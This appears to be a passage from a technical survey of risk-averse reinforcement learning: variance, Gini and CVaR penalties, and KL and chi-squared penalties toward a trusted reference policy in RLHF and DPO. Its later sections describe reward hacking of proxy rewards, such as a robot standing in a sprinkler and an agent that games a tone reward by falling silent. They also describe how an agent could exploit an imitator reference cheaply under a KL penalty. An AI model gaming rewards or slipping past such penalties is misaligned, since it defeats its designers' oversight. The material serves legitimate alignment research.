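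Their proof encodes a number puzzle as a decision process. The puzzle is to decide whether a list of positive whole numbers, such as 3, 5, 8 and 10, can be split into two groups with equal sums. Half the time, the process ends at once with a return of 0. The other half of the time, the agent walks through one state per number and chooses at each whether to gain or lose that number. Since half of all runs return 0, the variance is zero only if the walk always returns 0 too. That requires the gains to cancel the losses, so the numbers gained and the numbers lost form two groups with equal sums. In this example, the agent can gain 3 and 10 and lose 5 and 8.

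Replacing the limit on variance with a penalty doesn't make the problem easier. If the agent maximises the mean minus 3 times the variance in this process, the best score is 0 when the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and negative otherwise. Computing the best score therefore reveals whether such a split exists. With 60 numbers, there are about 10¹⁸ ways to choose the signs.

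The difficulty comes from the size of the rewards. If rewards are whole numbers between −10 and 10 and a run has 50 steps, the accumulated reward can take only 1,001 values, and the agent can include it in the state. E[X] and E[X²] are then both linear in how often the agent reaches each combination of state and accumulated reward. A linear program can find the smallest E[X²] for any given mean, and subtracting the squared mean gives the smallest variance for that mean. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use this to build approximation algorithms whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the rewards. In the puzzle, the numbers can be so large that there are exponentially many possible totals.

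An agent that ignores its accumulated reward has a harder problem and does worse. Suppose the first step pays 0 or 1 at random, and the second offers a reward of 1 that the agent may decline. An agent that remembers the first reward can guarantee a return of exactly 1 by taking the second reward only if the first was 0, but an agent without that memory cannot eliminate the variance. For policies that depend only on the state and the time, Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that the problem stays NP-hard even when every reward is −1, 0 or 1.

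Standard methods can minimise return variance when comparing only policies whose expected returns match in every state. Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, considers this special case, where the variance obeys a Bellman equation with discount factor γ² and a modified reward. This approach can choose among policies that tie on average return, but it can't trade return for safety because it never compares policies with different means.

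### Alternating updates for the per-step variance

The per-step variance avoids the accumulated reward altogether. Under an occupancy d, it is

Var(r) = E[r²] − (E[r])²

Because this is concave in d rather than convex, duality can fail, and Zhang and colleagues can't apply their main algorithm directly.

They add a second distribution μ over state-action pairs and tie it to d with a quadratic penalty of strength M. Up to scaling, the new objective is

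E_d[r] − c { (E_d[r])² − 2 E_μ[r] E_d[r] + E_μ[r²] } − (M/2) ‖μ − d‖²

When μ = d, the expression in braces is exactly the variance and the last term is zero. The objective is concave in d when μ is fixed, and the main algorithm can maximise it. It is also concave in μ when d is fixed, and this maximisation has a closed-form solution. The method uses block-coordinate ascent, alternating between these two maximisations.

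The objective isn't concave in d and μ jointly, because of the product E_μ[r] E_d[r]. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove only that the method gets close to a stationary point of the substitute objective, not of the original one. At such a point, small changes to d or μ bring almost no improvement in the substitute objective.

For the two-action agent from the discussion of convexity, the result depends on the starting point. One action always earns 0 and the other always earns 1. Let p be the share of time on the action that earns 1, with c = 2 and M = 10. From p = 0.5, the updates climb to p = 1, which scores 1. From p = 0.1, they settle at p ≈ 0.04, which scores about −0.04 under the original objective, worse than the 0 the agent would score by never choosing that action. A larger M brings the substitute closer to the original, but each round then moves d less, and the paper's sample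 requirement per round grows with M².

### Searching over the mean

There is a simpler way to handle the squared term. For any number m,

E[(r − m)²] = Var(r) + (E[r] − m)²

so the variance is the smallest value of E[(r − m)²], reached when m equals the mean. The penalised problem becomes

max over m of max over d of E_d[ r − c(r − m)² ]

With m fixed, the inner problem is an ordinary decision problem with the reward r − c(r − m)², and any standard algorithm solves it. The outer problem is a search over the single number m, like the search for the target z in CVaR.

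In the two-action example, the paying action is better whenever m exceeds 0.25. For smaller m, the agent never chooses it, and the score peaks at 0 when m = 0. For larger m, the score peaks at 1 when m = 1. A method that alternates between setting m to the current mean and finding the best policy for that m will stop at the lower peak if m starts below 0.25. A search over the whole range from 0 to 1 finds both peaks.

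A coarse search over m is enough. If the search tries a value of m within h of the best policy's mean, the best policy's score at that m is at most ch² below its true value. The policy the search finds scores at least as well, and its true value is never lower than its score, so it is within ch² of the best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and c = 10, trying 101 evenly spaced values of m guarantees a policy within 0.00025 of the best. The per-step variance is nonconvex only through a single number, the average reward, so a computer can get near the global optimum by solving about a hundred ordinary problems.

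*Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Ma, 2023) turns this idea into an exact algorithm for undiscounted long-run averages. The algorithm solves the inner problem at some m and gets a policy with mean μ. No policy whose mean is closer to m than μ is can have a better true score, because it scored no higher in the inner problem despite a smaller deduction for missing m. The algorithm therefore deletes the interval from m − |m − μ| to m + |m − μ|, moves to the middle of a remaining interval, and stops when nothing is left. In the worst case, the number of rounds is one more than twice the number of deterministic policies, which is exponential in the number of states.

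In practice the method was much faster. Xia and Ma tested it on an inventory problem with a storage capacity of 4 and 120 deterministic policies, and it finished in 6 rounds. The best penalised cost was 4.500, and there were two other local optima, at 5.376 and 6.382. Over 50 repetitions, an earlier local method ended at different optima depending on where it started. The earlier method's disadvantage grew with larger capacities, which had more local optima. A larger weight on the variance also added local optima, while a small weight left only one.

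Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, apply the same identity to the variance of the total return. Fixing m is no longer enough to give an ordinary problem, because (X − m)² depends on the whole run. The agent also has to track how much of m it has yet to earn, and at the end it incurs a penalty of c times the square of the remainder. The NP-hardness reappears in this extra state variable, which can take exponentially many values.

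Their algorithm alternates between optimizing the policy and optimizing m, so in general it is guaranteed to find only a local optimum. They prove that it finds the global optimum under an extra condition, which the classical multi-period portfolio problem meets. In their experiments, it found the global optimum for portfolios and for controlling a queue, but only local optima for inventory management.

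### The grid test

Zhang and colleagues tested their variance penalty on a 10 × 10 grid with two routes from start to goal, where the agent sometimes slipped at random. Some cells had negative rewards, and the most negative lay along one of the routes. The risk-neutral agent passed near those cells, while the cautious agent took the other route and still reached the goal. Over 100 simulated runs, the two agents had similar average returns, but the cautious agent's return varied less.

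This experiment shows that alternating updates can find a sensible policy on a small problem, and that penalising the per-step variance can also reduce the return variance. It is weak evidence about safety. The reward already represented the danger as cells with unusually negative values, so the test couldn't show whether variance indicates a danger that the reward leaves out. A hundred runs are also too few to measure rare accidents, since an accident with a 1% chance per run has a 37% chance of not appearing in any of them. The experiment used only one map, which was small enough that a search over m could have checked whether the policy was globally optimal.

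### What variance misses

A variance penalty can make an agent turn down reward after good luck. Suppose a small fraction ε of runs is heading for a return X above the mean. One more unit of reward in those runs raises the mean by ε and the variance by about 2ε(X − E[X]). With penalty weight c, the agent's score therefore falls if X is more than 1/(2c) above the mean, which matters when a few runs go extremely well. This does no harm in the grid with the pit, because the weight needed to avoid the pit is 0.011 and the best return is about 3 points above the mean.

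*The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* (2022) proves that this behaviour is unavoidable when rewards are non-negative and runs have no fixed length. Once the accumulated reward passes a computable threshold, an optimal policy must minimise the expected reward from then on. Mannor and Tsitsiklis likewise warn that an agent with large early gains may seek losses.

Return variance also does not measure harm when neither the environment nor the policy is random. Every policy then has a return variance of zero, so the penalty never changes the agent's choice. *TRAM* (Chehade, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection and adds that a path with low variance can cross a dangerous region while a safer path varies more for harmless reasons. If a third route in the grid avoided both the pit and the seedlings but passed a gate that sometimes takes an extra step to open, a variance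 penalty would count it as riskier than a route that always tramples the seedlings.

In a predictable world, the per-step variance can still be positive, but only because rewards are uneven, as in the maze. Chehade and colleagues instead penalise time spent in a danger zone or divergence from trusted behaviour. These penalties can detect harm that never affects the return, but only if someone has marked the zone or supplied the trusted behaviour.

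### Other measures of spread

Penalizing semivariance instead of variance counts only outcomes below the mean, but agents can still refuse reward, as Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024) show in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*. Suppose half of all runs return 0 and the other half return 20, so the mean is 10 and the semivariance is 50. Earning 2 more in the good runs raises the mean to 11, but it also leaves the bad runs further below the mean, which raises the semivariance to 60.5. If the score is the mean minus 0.2 times the semivariance, it falls from 0 to −1.1. Baier and colleagues construct such a case for every positive weight.

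Another possible penalty is the mean absolute deviation, E|X − E[X]|, which grows in proportion to the distance from the mean, whereas variance grows with its square. If the penalty's weight is at most 1/2, some optimal policy always goes on maximising reward once the run has earned enough. Above 1/2, this is not guaranteed. A simpler option is to penalise only the shortfall below a fixed threshold. The threshold doesn't move when good runs get better, so extra reward never increases the penalty.

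Luo and colleagues propose the Gini deviation, half the average distance between the returns of two independent runs:

D(X) = ½ E|X₁ − X₂|

Replacing the distance with its square would give the variance. For the short route past the pit, D is about 3.0, and a weight above 0.66 is enough to make the agent take the long route. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, D also grows tenfold and the choice stays the same, whereas the variance would grow a hundredfold. (Luo and colleagues also write that the variance is at least √3 times D. That inequality holds for the standard deviation. The variance can be far smaller than D when rewards are in small units.)

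The mean minus c times the Gini deviation D is a weighted average of the return's quantiles, with weights that fall steadily from 1 + c for the worst outcome to 1 − c for the best. If c is at most 1, no weight is negative, and the result is a spectral risk measure. If c is greater than 1, the best outcomes have negative weights, so extra reward in those outcomes lowers the objective.

| Penalty on the total return | When extra reward can lower the score | Known difficulty of finding the best policy |
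|---|---|---|
| Variance | At any weight | EXPTIME-hard |
| Semivariance | At any weight | Not settled |
| Mean absolute deviation | At weights above 1/2 | Quadratic program of exponential size, for weights up to 1/2 |
| Gini deviation | At weights above 1 | Luo and colleagues offer only a gradient method |
| Shortfall below a fixed threshold | Never | Polynomial in the size of the rewards |

Baier and colleagues list all of these difficulties, except the Gini deviation's, for undiscounted rewards and runs of no fixed length. EXPTIME-hard means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Monotone mean-variance also keeps extra reward from lowering the objective, by ignoring reward above a cap.

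Luo and colleagues compared their Gini method with four variance-based methods. In the maze, raising the goal reward from 20 to 40 did not change the safe path's risk, but the three methods that penalise return variance got worse, and the one that penalises per-step variance no longer found the path. In a lunar landing simulator, they added random rewards with a standard deviation of 90 for landing on the right half of the ground. None of the variance-based methods learned to land reliably. The Gini method earned about as much as a risk-neutral agent and landed on the left more often.

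Luo and colleagues argue that the squared returns in the gradient estimates make learning unstable when returns are large. Shrinking the rewards to fix this can change the best policy. The Gini method also has a drawback, since it needs a batch of complete runs for every update. In tests on three simulated robots, the per-step variance method also learned to avoid noisy regions. The risk in all of these tests came from random rewards, so they measure aversion to spread. Like a variance penalty, a Gini penalty would not discourage a harm that happens the same way every time.

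### Limits on the chance of failure

Many safety requirements limit the chance of failure, for example to below 2%. The chance of failure is linear in the distribution, so such a limit adds one linear constraint to the linear program over occupancies. The limit is still not convex in the outcomes, as the example of two robots sharing a job showed. If failure means reaching the pit, a flag in the state can record it.

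In the grid, a 2% limit on falls lets the agent take the short route in 40% of runs, since 0.4 × 5% = 2%. Its expected return is then 12.66. The multiplier on this constraint has the same effect as raising the pit penalty from 50 to 94, at which the two routes have equal expected returns. With a limit, the designer doesn't have to guess that penalty, although the calculation still needs the true chance of a slip.

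Failure can also mean that the return falls below some threshold, in which case the state has to include the accumulated reward. Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest deposit that keeps the chance of a shortfall within a fixed limit. VaR is neither convex nor concave in the distribution, but finding the smallest achievable chance of a shortfall for a given deposit is an ordinary decision problem. That chance never rises as the deposit grows, so bisection over deposits finds the lowest achievable VaR.

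VaR does not measure how bad the outcomes beyond its threshold are, so an agent that minimises it at the 7% level walks past the pit no matter how deep it is. A limit on the chance of failure also counts every failure as equally bad.

### Why designers still choose nonconvex penalties

A penalty on deviations in both directions is correct when the goal is consistency. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give the example of a process that deposits material on a surface, where the manufacturer wants the components to be alike, so too much material is as unwelcome as too little.

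Variance is familiar and easy to estimate. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) starts from the mean return minus a multiple of the return's variance. To get a Bellman equation, it subtracts an estimate of the spread of each action's return at every step and caps the estimate so that the updates converge. These deductions add up over a run, so the algorithm converges to a different objective, closer to the nested measures that apply risk at every step.

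An agent with a variance penalty also never needs to randomise, unlike the agent in the grid with two danger zones, so its behaviour is easier to inspect and repeat.

The most general reason is that an aversion to uncertain returns conflicts with convexity in the distribution. Choosing between two policies by coin toss adds uncertainty about the return, so a penalty on that uncertainty should be concave in the distribution. Variance, the Gini deviation, the entropic measure and −CVaR all are. A convex penalty can keep an agent near trusted behaviour or spread its exposure, but it can't represent a general aversion to uncertain returns.

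## Staying close to a trusted reference: KL and chi-squared penalties

The best-known convex caution penalty penalizes an agent for departing from behaviour that people already trust. It is usually a KL divergence, which also penalizes the imagined adversary in the entropic risk measure for changing the odds. A weaker penalty there makes the agent more careful, because the adversary can change the odds more to hurt it, whereas a weaker penalty here makes the agent bolder, because it can change its own behaviour more to earn reward.

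In the grid with the pit, the earlier reference policy goes right at S, towards the pit, 10% of the time. An agent that maximises expected return minus the KL divergence from this policy, with a weight of 1, goes right 45% of the time. The penalty stops it from always taking the short route, but it still falls into the pit more than four times as often as the reference. An agent that uses the entropic measure with β above 0.0155 never goes right.

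### Where the knowledge of harm comes from

Zhang and colleagues tested a KL penalty by changing a task after a policy had learned it. On a 10 × 10 grid, they trained a risk-neutral policy with a reward of −5 in a hazardous area, 0.3 in ordinary cells and 1 at the goal. They then set the hazardous area's reward to 0 and changed how often the agent slipped. A risk-neutral agent trained on the new task walked through the area. An agent with a KL penalty towards the old policy's occupancy avoided the area and learned faster.

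Nothing in the new task marked those cells as harmful. The agent avoided them because the old reward of −5 had shaped the reference, and the penalty kept the agent close to it. If the reference had learned from a reward of 0 there, the same penalty would have given the agent no reason to stay away. Zhang and colleagues compare their agent to a mouse that has been shocked by its food and refuses to eat even after the current is off. The same penalty produces useful caution if the new reward omits a real hazard, and wasteful caution if the hazard has gone.

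### The KL penalty in language-model training

Developers of a chatbot usually start with a model that has learned to imitate good replies, and this model becomes the reference. People compare pairs of its replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns scores that predict their choices. In the usual model of such choices, named after Bradley and Terry, a reply that scores one point higher wins with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. The developers then train the language model to maximise

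E[r(x, a)] − c KL(π‖π_ref)

where x is a prompt, a is a reply and π is the policy in training. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model has learned only from replies that the reference tends to give, so its scores are less reliable for unusual ones. The penalty discourages the language model from moving far towards them.

The best policy has a closed form. The calculation is the one for the KL adversary, with the sign of the reward reversed:

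π*(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) exp(r(x, a)/c)/Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each additional c points of reward multiplies a reply's relative probability by e. In the grid, the short route returns 1.98 more on average, so with c = 1 the odds of going right rise from 1/9 to e^1.98/9 ≈ 0.80, which is the 45% probability given above. Replies that the reference never gives still have probability zero, and two replies with the same reward keep their relative probabilities.

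Direct preference optimisation (DPO) solves this formula for the reward, which equals c log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when people compare two replies to the same prompt, so DPO can fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and still keep the KL penalty.

In practice the KL penalty often isn't enough to prevent overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising during training while the real quality of the replies starts to fall. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes this common pattern.

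### Small changes of action, large changes of state

The RLHF penalty compares action probabilities. For single replies, this is equivalent to comparing occupancies, because the model's replies don't affect which prompt comes next. They are no longer equivalent when the model holds a conversation or uses tools, because its actions then affect its later inputs.

Suppose a reference policy steps one tile left or right with equal probability, and a trained agent steps right 60% of the time. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is only 0.02 at each step. After 400 steps, the reference is usually within 40 tiles of where it started, while the agent is about 80 tiles to the right.

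*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows the same effect in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. One policy chose insulin doses with nearly the same probabilities as the reference, but tended to give slightly less. Over time, this took the simulated patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The paper also proves that almost all penalties based only on action probabilities cannot give a lower bound on the change in true reward.

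Adding up the action penalties over a run gives some protection, because the KL divergence between two occupancies is at most the discounted sum of the expected action divergences. This sum equals their discounted average divided by 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.99, an average of 0.02 allows an occupancy divergence of up to 2. A designer who looks only at the per-step average can underestimate the change in behaviour by a factor of 100.

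### What a correlated proxy guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation κ with the true reward across the state-action pairs that the reference visits. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. In ordinary traffic, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But an agent that controls some of the cars can raise the average speed by blocking the on-ramps. The main road then flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. They say reward hacking occurs when an agent optimises the proxy and ends up with less true reward than the reference.

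Let G̃ be the agent's gain over the reference in average proxy reward, in units of the proxy's standard deviation under the reference. Let G be the corresponding gain in true reward. The theorem is

G ≥ (1/κ) { G̃ − √((1 − κ²) χ²(d‖d_ref)) }

The proof uses the fact that, under the reference, the standardised proxy equals κ times the standardised true reward plus √(1 − κ²) times a remainder with variance 1 and no correlation with the true reward. By the chi-squared inequality for errors, no policy can raise the remainder's average by more than √χ², so the remainder can add at most √(1 − κ²)·√χ² to the proxy. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

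If κ = 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 4, a proxy gain of more than 1.2 standard deviations rules out reward hacking. A designer can measure the proxy gain and the divergence, but κ depends on the true reward and must be estimated. If the agent visits any state-action pair that the reference never visits, the divergence is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

The theorem suggests maximising the expected proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − κ²) times the proxy's standard deviation. A better proxy therefore needs a smaller penalty. The objective can't guarantee an improvement in every task, since some tasks may have no policy whose proxy gain exceeds its penalty.

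Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the lowest true reward that is consistent with a given correlation:

G ≥ κG̃ − √(1 − κ²) √(χ²(d‖d_ref) − G̃²)

Any policy with a proxy gain of G̃ has a chi-squared divergence of at least G̃², so this formula penalizes only the divergence above that minimum. The new penalty is still convex in the occupancy. It gives a tighter bound than the original theorem, but some algebra shows that the two bounds are positive in exactly the same cases, so the new formula doesn't rule out reward hacking for any more policies. It can, however, change which policy ranks best.

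### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments, each with a reward that an agent can exploit:

- In traffic control, the proxy is average speed and the true reward counts commuting time.
- In pandemic control, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions.
- In glucose control, the proxy emphasises the cost of insulin and the true reward measures the patient's health.
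- In the language-model test, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the truth.
- In a small grid, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using each method's best penalty weight. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands. The occupancy penalties compare state-action pairs.

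| Environment | Reference | No penalty | Action KL | Action chi-squared | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as action | same as action |
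| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the agent did far worse than the reference everywhere. In glucose control, the action penalties only raised its performance to about the reference's level. The occupancy penalties closed more than 80% of the gap between the reference and an agent trained on the true reward, which scored −43.4. Nearly all of that improvement came from comparing occupancies instead of actions, and the choice of divergence made little difference.

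The choice of divergence mattered more in the tomato grid, where chi-squared scored 9.17 and KL 6.86. In the language-model test, chi-squared led by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27). In pandemic control, the best penalty was a KL penalty that compared only the states visited. It scored −10.24, far below the −2.65 of an agent trained on the true reward.

These results also somewhat overstate how well every penalty would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best weight, which a designer who has only the proxy can't do.

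Occupancy penalties are harder to compute than action penalties. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a separate discriminator network to distinguish the agent's state-action pairs from the reference's. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's occupancy to the reference's, and the agent loses reward wherever this ratio is high. The estimate must be updated as the agent changes.

Liu and colleagues found that the original discriminator got too few updates, so the agent still visited pairs that the reference never did. More training sharply reduced these visits. In pandemic and glucose control they detected no such pairs, but they acknowledge that the discriminator may have missed rare ones. Their own method had the best worst-case returns and stayed competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is less surprising than the true-reward result, because their method optimises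 the worst case directly.

### Rare states under KL and chi-squared

Raising a state's probability from 0.000001 to 0.01 adds only about 0.09 to KL but 100 to chi-squared. With a penalty weight of 1, an agent with a KL penalty will make this change if it gains about a tenth of a point of average reward. Even with the square root of chi-squared, which Laidlaw and colleagues propose as the penalty, the agent would need to gain about 10 points.

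The optimal policies differ in the same way. For a single prompt, a chi-squared penalty with weight c leads to

π*(a) = π_ref(a) { 1 + (r(a) − r̄)/(2c) }

where r̄ is the reference's average reward, provided that no probability comes out negative. Probabilities rise in a straight line with the proxy reward, so the gain in true reward is the covariance of the two rewards divided by 2c. This is positive for any positively correlated proxy. Under KL, probabilities rise exponentially, so a few replies with extreme scores can dominate the result even if they contribute almost nothing to the correlation under the reference.

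Huang and colleagues construct a case with one safe reply and two rare ones. The reference gives the safe reply half the time, and people value it at 0.5. One rare reply is worth 1, and the other is worth 0, as are all the remaining replies. Suppose each rare reply has a probability of 1 in 2,000 and the developers collect 1,000 comparisons. There is a 14% chance that neither rare reply appears in the data. In that case, the reward model may give the worthless rare reply a score of 1.

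With a weight of 0.05, the KL-optimal policy then gives the worthless reply about 96% of the time. Adding half of chi-squared to KL, with the same weight on the sum, reduces this to about 0.5%. A larger weight on KL alone would also make the worthless reply rarer, but it would keep the policy close to the reference even when the reward model is right.

Huang and colleagues' chi-squared preference optimisation applies this combined penalty through a small change to DPO. It replaces DPO's logarithm of π/π_ref with the logarithm plus the ratio itself. Under their assumptions, its result competes with any policy whose replies the data cover well. The number of comparisons it needs depends on that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference, whereas the number DPO needs depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent.

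One experiment compared the two methods on summarising online posts, using a model with a billion parameters. GPT-4o judged how often each method's summaries beat a baseline.

| Penalty weight | Passes through the data | DPO wins | Chi-squared method wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
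| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At DPO's standard setting, a weight of 0.05 and one pass over the data, the difference between the two methods is within the noise. The chi-squared method helps by reducing the damage from a badly chosen weight or too much training. However, the same weight isn't equally strict in both methods, because the chi-squared method adds a second penalty on top of KL.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

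A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, which makes extreme values more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward has heavy-tailed errors. For any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy has an average reward above the target and a KL divergence from the reference below the limit.

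For example, let the chance that the reward model overrates a reply by more than t be 1/t³. Under the reference, the probability of an error above a million is then 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises this probability to one in ten thousand increases the average reward by about 150, with a KL divergence of only 0.003. With a higher threshold, a policy could achieve the same increase with a lower divergence. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum, whatever the weight. The chi-squared divergence of the same policy is about 10 billion, consistent with the earlier inequality that bounds any error with finite variance.

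If the quality people care about is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference provides almost no more of it than the reference does. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the expected quality of the optimal policy grow without bound. They think the independence condition fails in practice. For instance, a reward model that overrates long replies makes errors that depend on length, which also affects quality.

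To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences from a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) of KL and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

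If the rewards are light-tailed, the errors are likely light-tailed too, but this is not certain, and other reward models may behave differently. The theorem shows only that bad policies with low divergence exist, and training may never find them. A designer can rule out this failure by capping the reward, though a capped reward can still be wrong.

### When the reference is an imitation

So far the reference has been the trusted policy itself. In practice it is often a model trained to imitate trusted people, and a policy can be close to the model without being close to the people. Suppose a gardener never steps on the seedlings, but an imitator that has watched the gardener for a while still gives that action a probability of 1%. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the gardener.

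*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how a capable agent could exploit this gap. The paper's imitator is an idealised Bayesian that considers every program that could explain the behaviour it has seen and gives shorter programs more weight. For every program that describes the human demonstrators, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some new event and then tries to maximise reward. Before the event, both programs fit the data equally well, so the imitator must give both non-negligible weight.

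If the longer program needs 20 extra bits, the imitator gives the switch a probability of at least about one in a million. The agent can wait for the event and make the switch for a one-off KL penalty of about 14 nats. Its behaviour afterwards adds no further penalty, even though the demonstrators might never have behaved that way. More demonstrations help very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

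The proof covers an imitator that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, as the reference. Mixtral also played a student, while the agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. A fixed penalty per token proved hard to tune, so the researchers gave the agent a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens.

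The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which the tone classifier scored as neutral, earning the agent half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its KL budget early to establish the silence, after which the reference policy itself predicted more silence. A language model judging the transcripts preferred the untrained teacher to the agent with a 10-nat budget 85% of the time, and to the agent with a 20-nat budget 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent was silent at least as often, even though the divergence per token was lower.

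This is a mild failure. It confirms that an agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour that is rare in its training data while incurring only a small KL penalty, but it doesn't test whether the most dangerous strategies are also simple. For the one-in-a-million switch, the chi-squared penalty would be about a million, compared with 14 for KL. Cohen and colleagues didn't test a chi-squared penalty, and it would penalise useful new behaviour just as heavily.

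They still prefer KL to total variation, which measures how much probability has moved but ignores how rare the new actions were. With a cap on total variation, an agent can move 1% of its probability to an action that the reference policy never takes. A finite KL divergence at least rules this out. They also prove that, under a cap on total variation, every action whose probability rises maximises the faulty reward, even if the reference policy is perfect.

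They propose a more pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The leftover probability is the chance that it asks a person for help. If the true model is in the set, the KL divergence from this imitator is at least as large as the divergence from the demonstrator. The agent asks for help less often over time, but nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator for language models.

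### Whether reasoning models keep the penalty

Reasoning models learn largely from problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, so their reward doesn't depend on a learned model of human preferences. GRPO, a common algorithm for this training, samples several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the version used for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, includes a KL penalty for moving away from the base model, and that some later work drops this penalty.

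With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the closed form multiplies the relative probability of every correct answer by e^(1/c). As c shrinks, the best policy approaches the base model restricted to correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Without the penalty, any policy that is always correct scores equally well, even one that solves each problem in only one way.

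The main argument for dropping the penalty is that it holds back exploration. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to answer quickly or stop reasoning early when it can. Its base model rarely does this, so a penalty for diverging from that model would discourage the behaviour being trained. The reason can also be practical. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed the reference model because it didn't fit in the memory of the two available processors alongside the model in training.

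The evidence on whether the penalty improves results is mixed. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing it changed accuracy only slightly. *APO* (2025) reports that a model that handles images and text learned to reason faster without the penalty, but later got worse as it forgot earlier knowledge. With the penalty, the model improved more steadily and did better on general benchmarks. In *Where to Look* (2026), a model had to move through a scene to reach a given viewpoint. Its success rate fell from 24.8% to 9.4% after reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 0.01, but only to 15.0% with a stronger weight of 0.05.

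Published training recipes therefore differ. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the penalty's strength by subject and finds that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a weight of 0.001 for problems with checkable answers and no penalty in its main runs on other tasks. If the penalty were meant to guard against reward errors, tasks without a reliable check would need it more. A weight of 0.001 is also close to no penalty, because under the closed form a correct answer's relative probability can grow by a factor of e^1000.

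Without a KL penalty, GRPO still clips its updates, which discourages large changes from one version of the policy to the next. But clipping doesn't compare the policy with the original model, so many small updates can add up to a large change from that model.

Even when developers keep the penalty, their code may not apply the one they intended. Training estimates KL from sampled text, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that a common method gives a biased gradient. In its tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the unbiased versions always did better. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also corrects the estimate. When the samples come from the current policy, the biased gradient is that of the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), which mainly penalises the agent for giving up things the reference does. The penalty for raising a state's probability from one in a million to 1% is only about 0.01, and it is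 hardly any larger if the reference never visits the state.

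## Protection against errors in the model and the reward

A KL penalty keeps an agent close to a trusted reference policy. An agent can also be cautious without a reference policy, by assuming that its model or its reward is wrong in the most harmful way. How well this works depends on which errors the designer allows for.

### Nature picks the odds

A robust decision process replaces the agent's single model with a set of possible models. An imaginary opponent, usually called nature, picks the transition probabilities in this set that hurt the agent most, and the agent looks for the policy with the best average return against that choice. If U(s, a) is the set of possible probabilities after action a in state s, Bellman's equation becomes

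V(s) = max over a of min over P̂ in U(s, a) of Σ P̂(s′) { r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) }

The reward is written with the next state s′ because nature's choice affects whether a step ends at the goal or in the pit.

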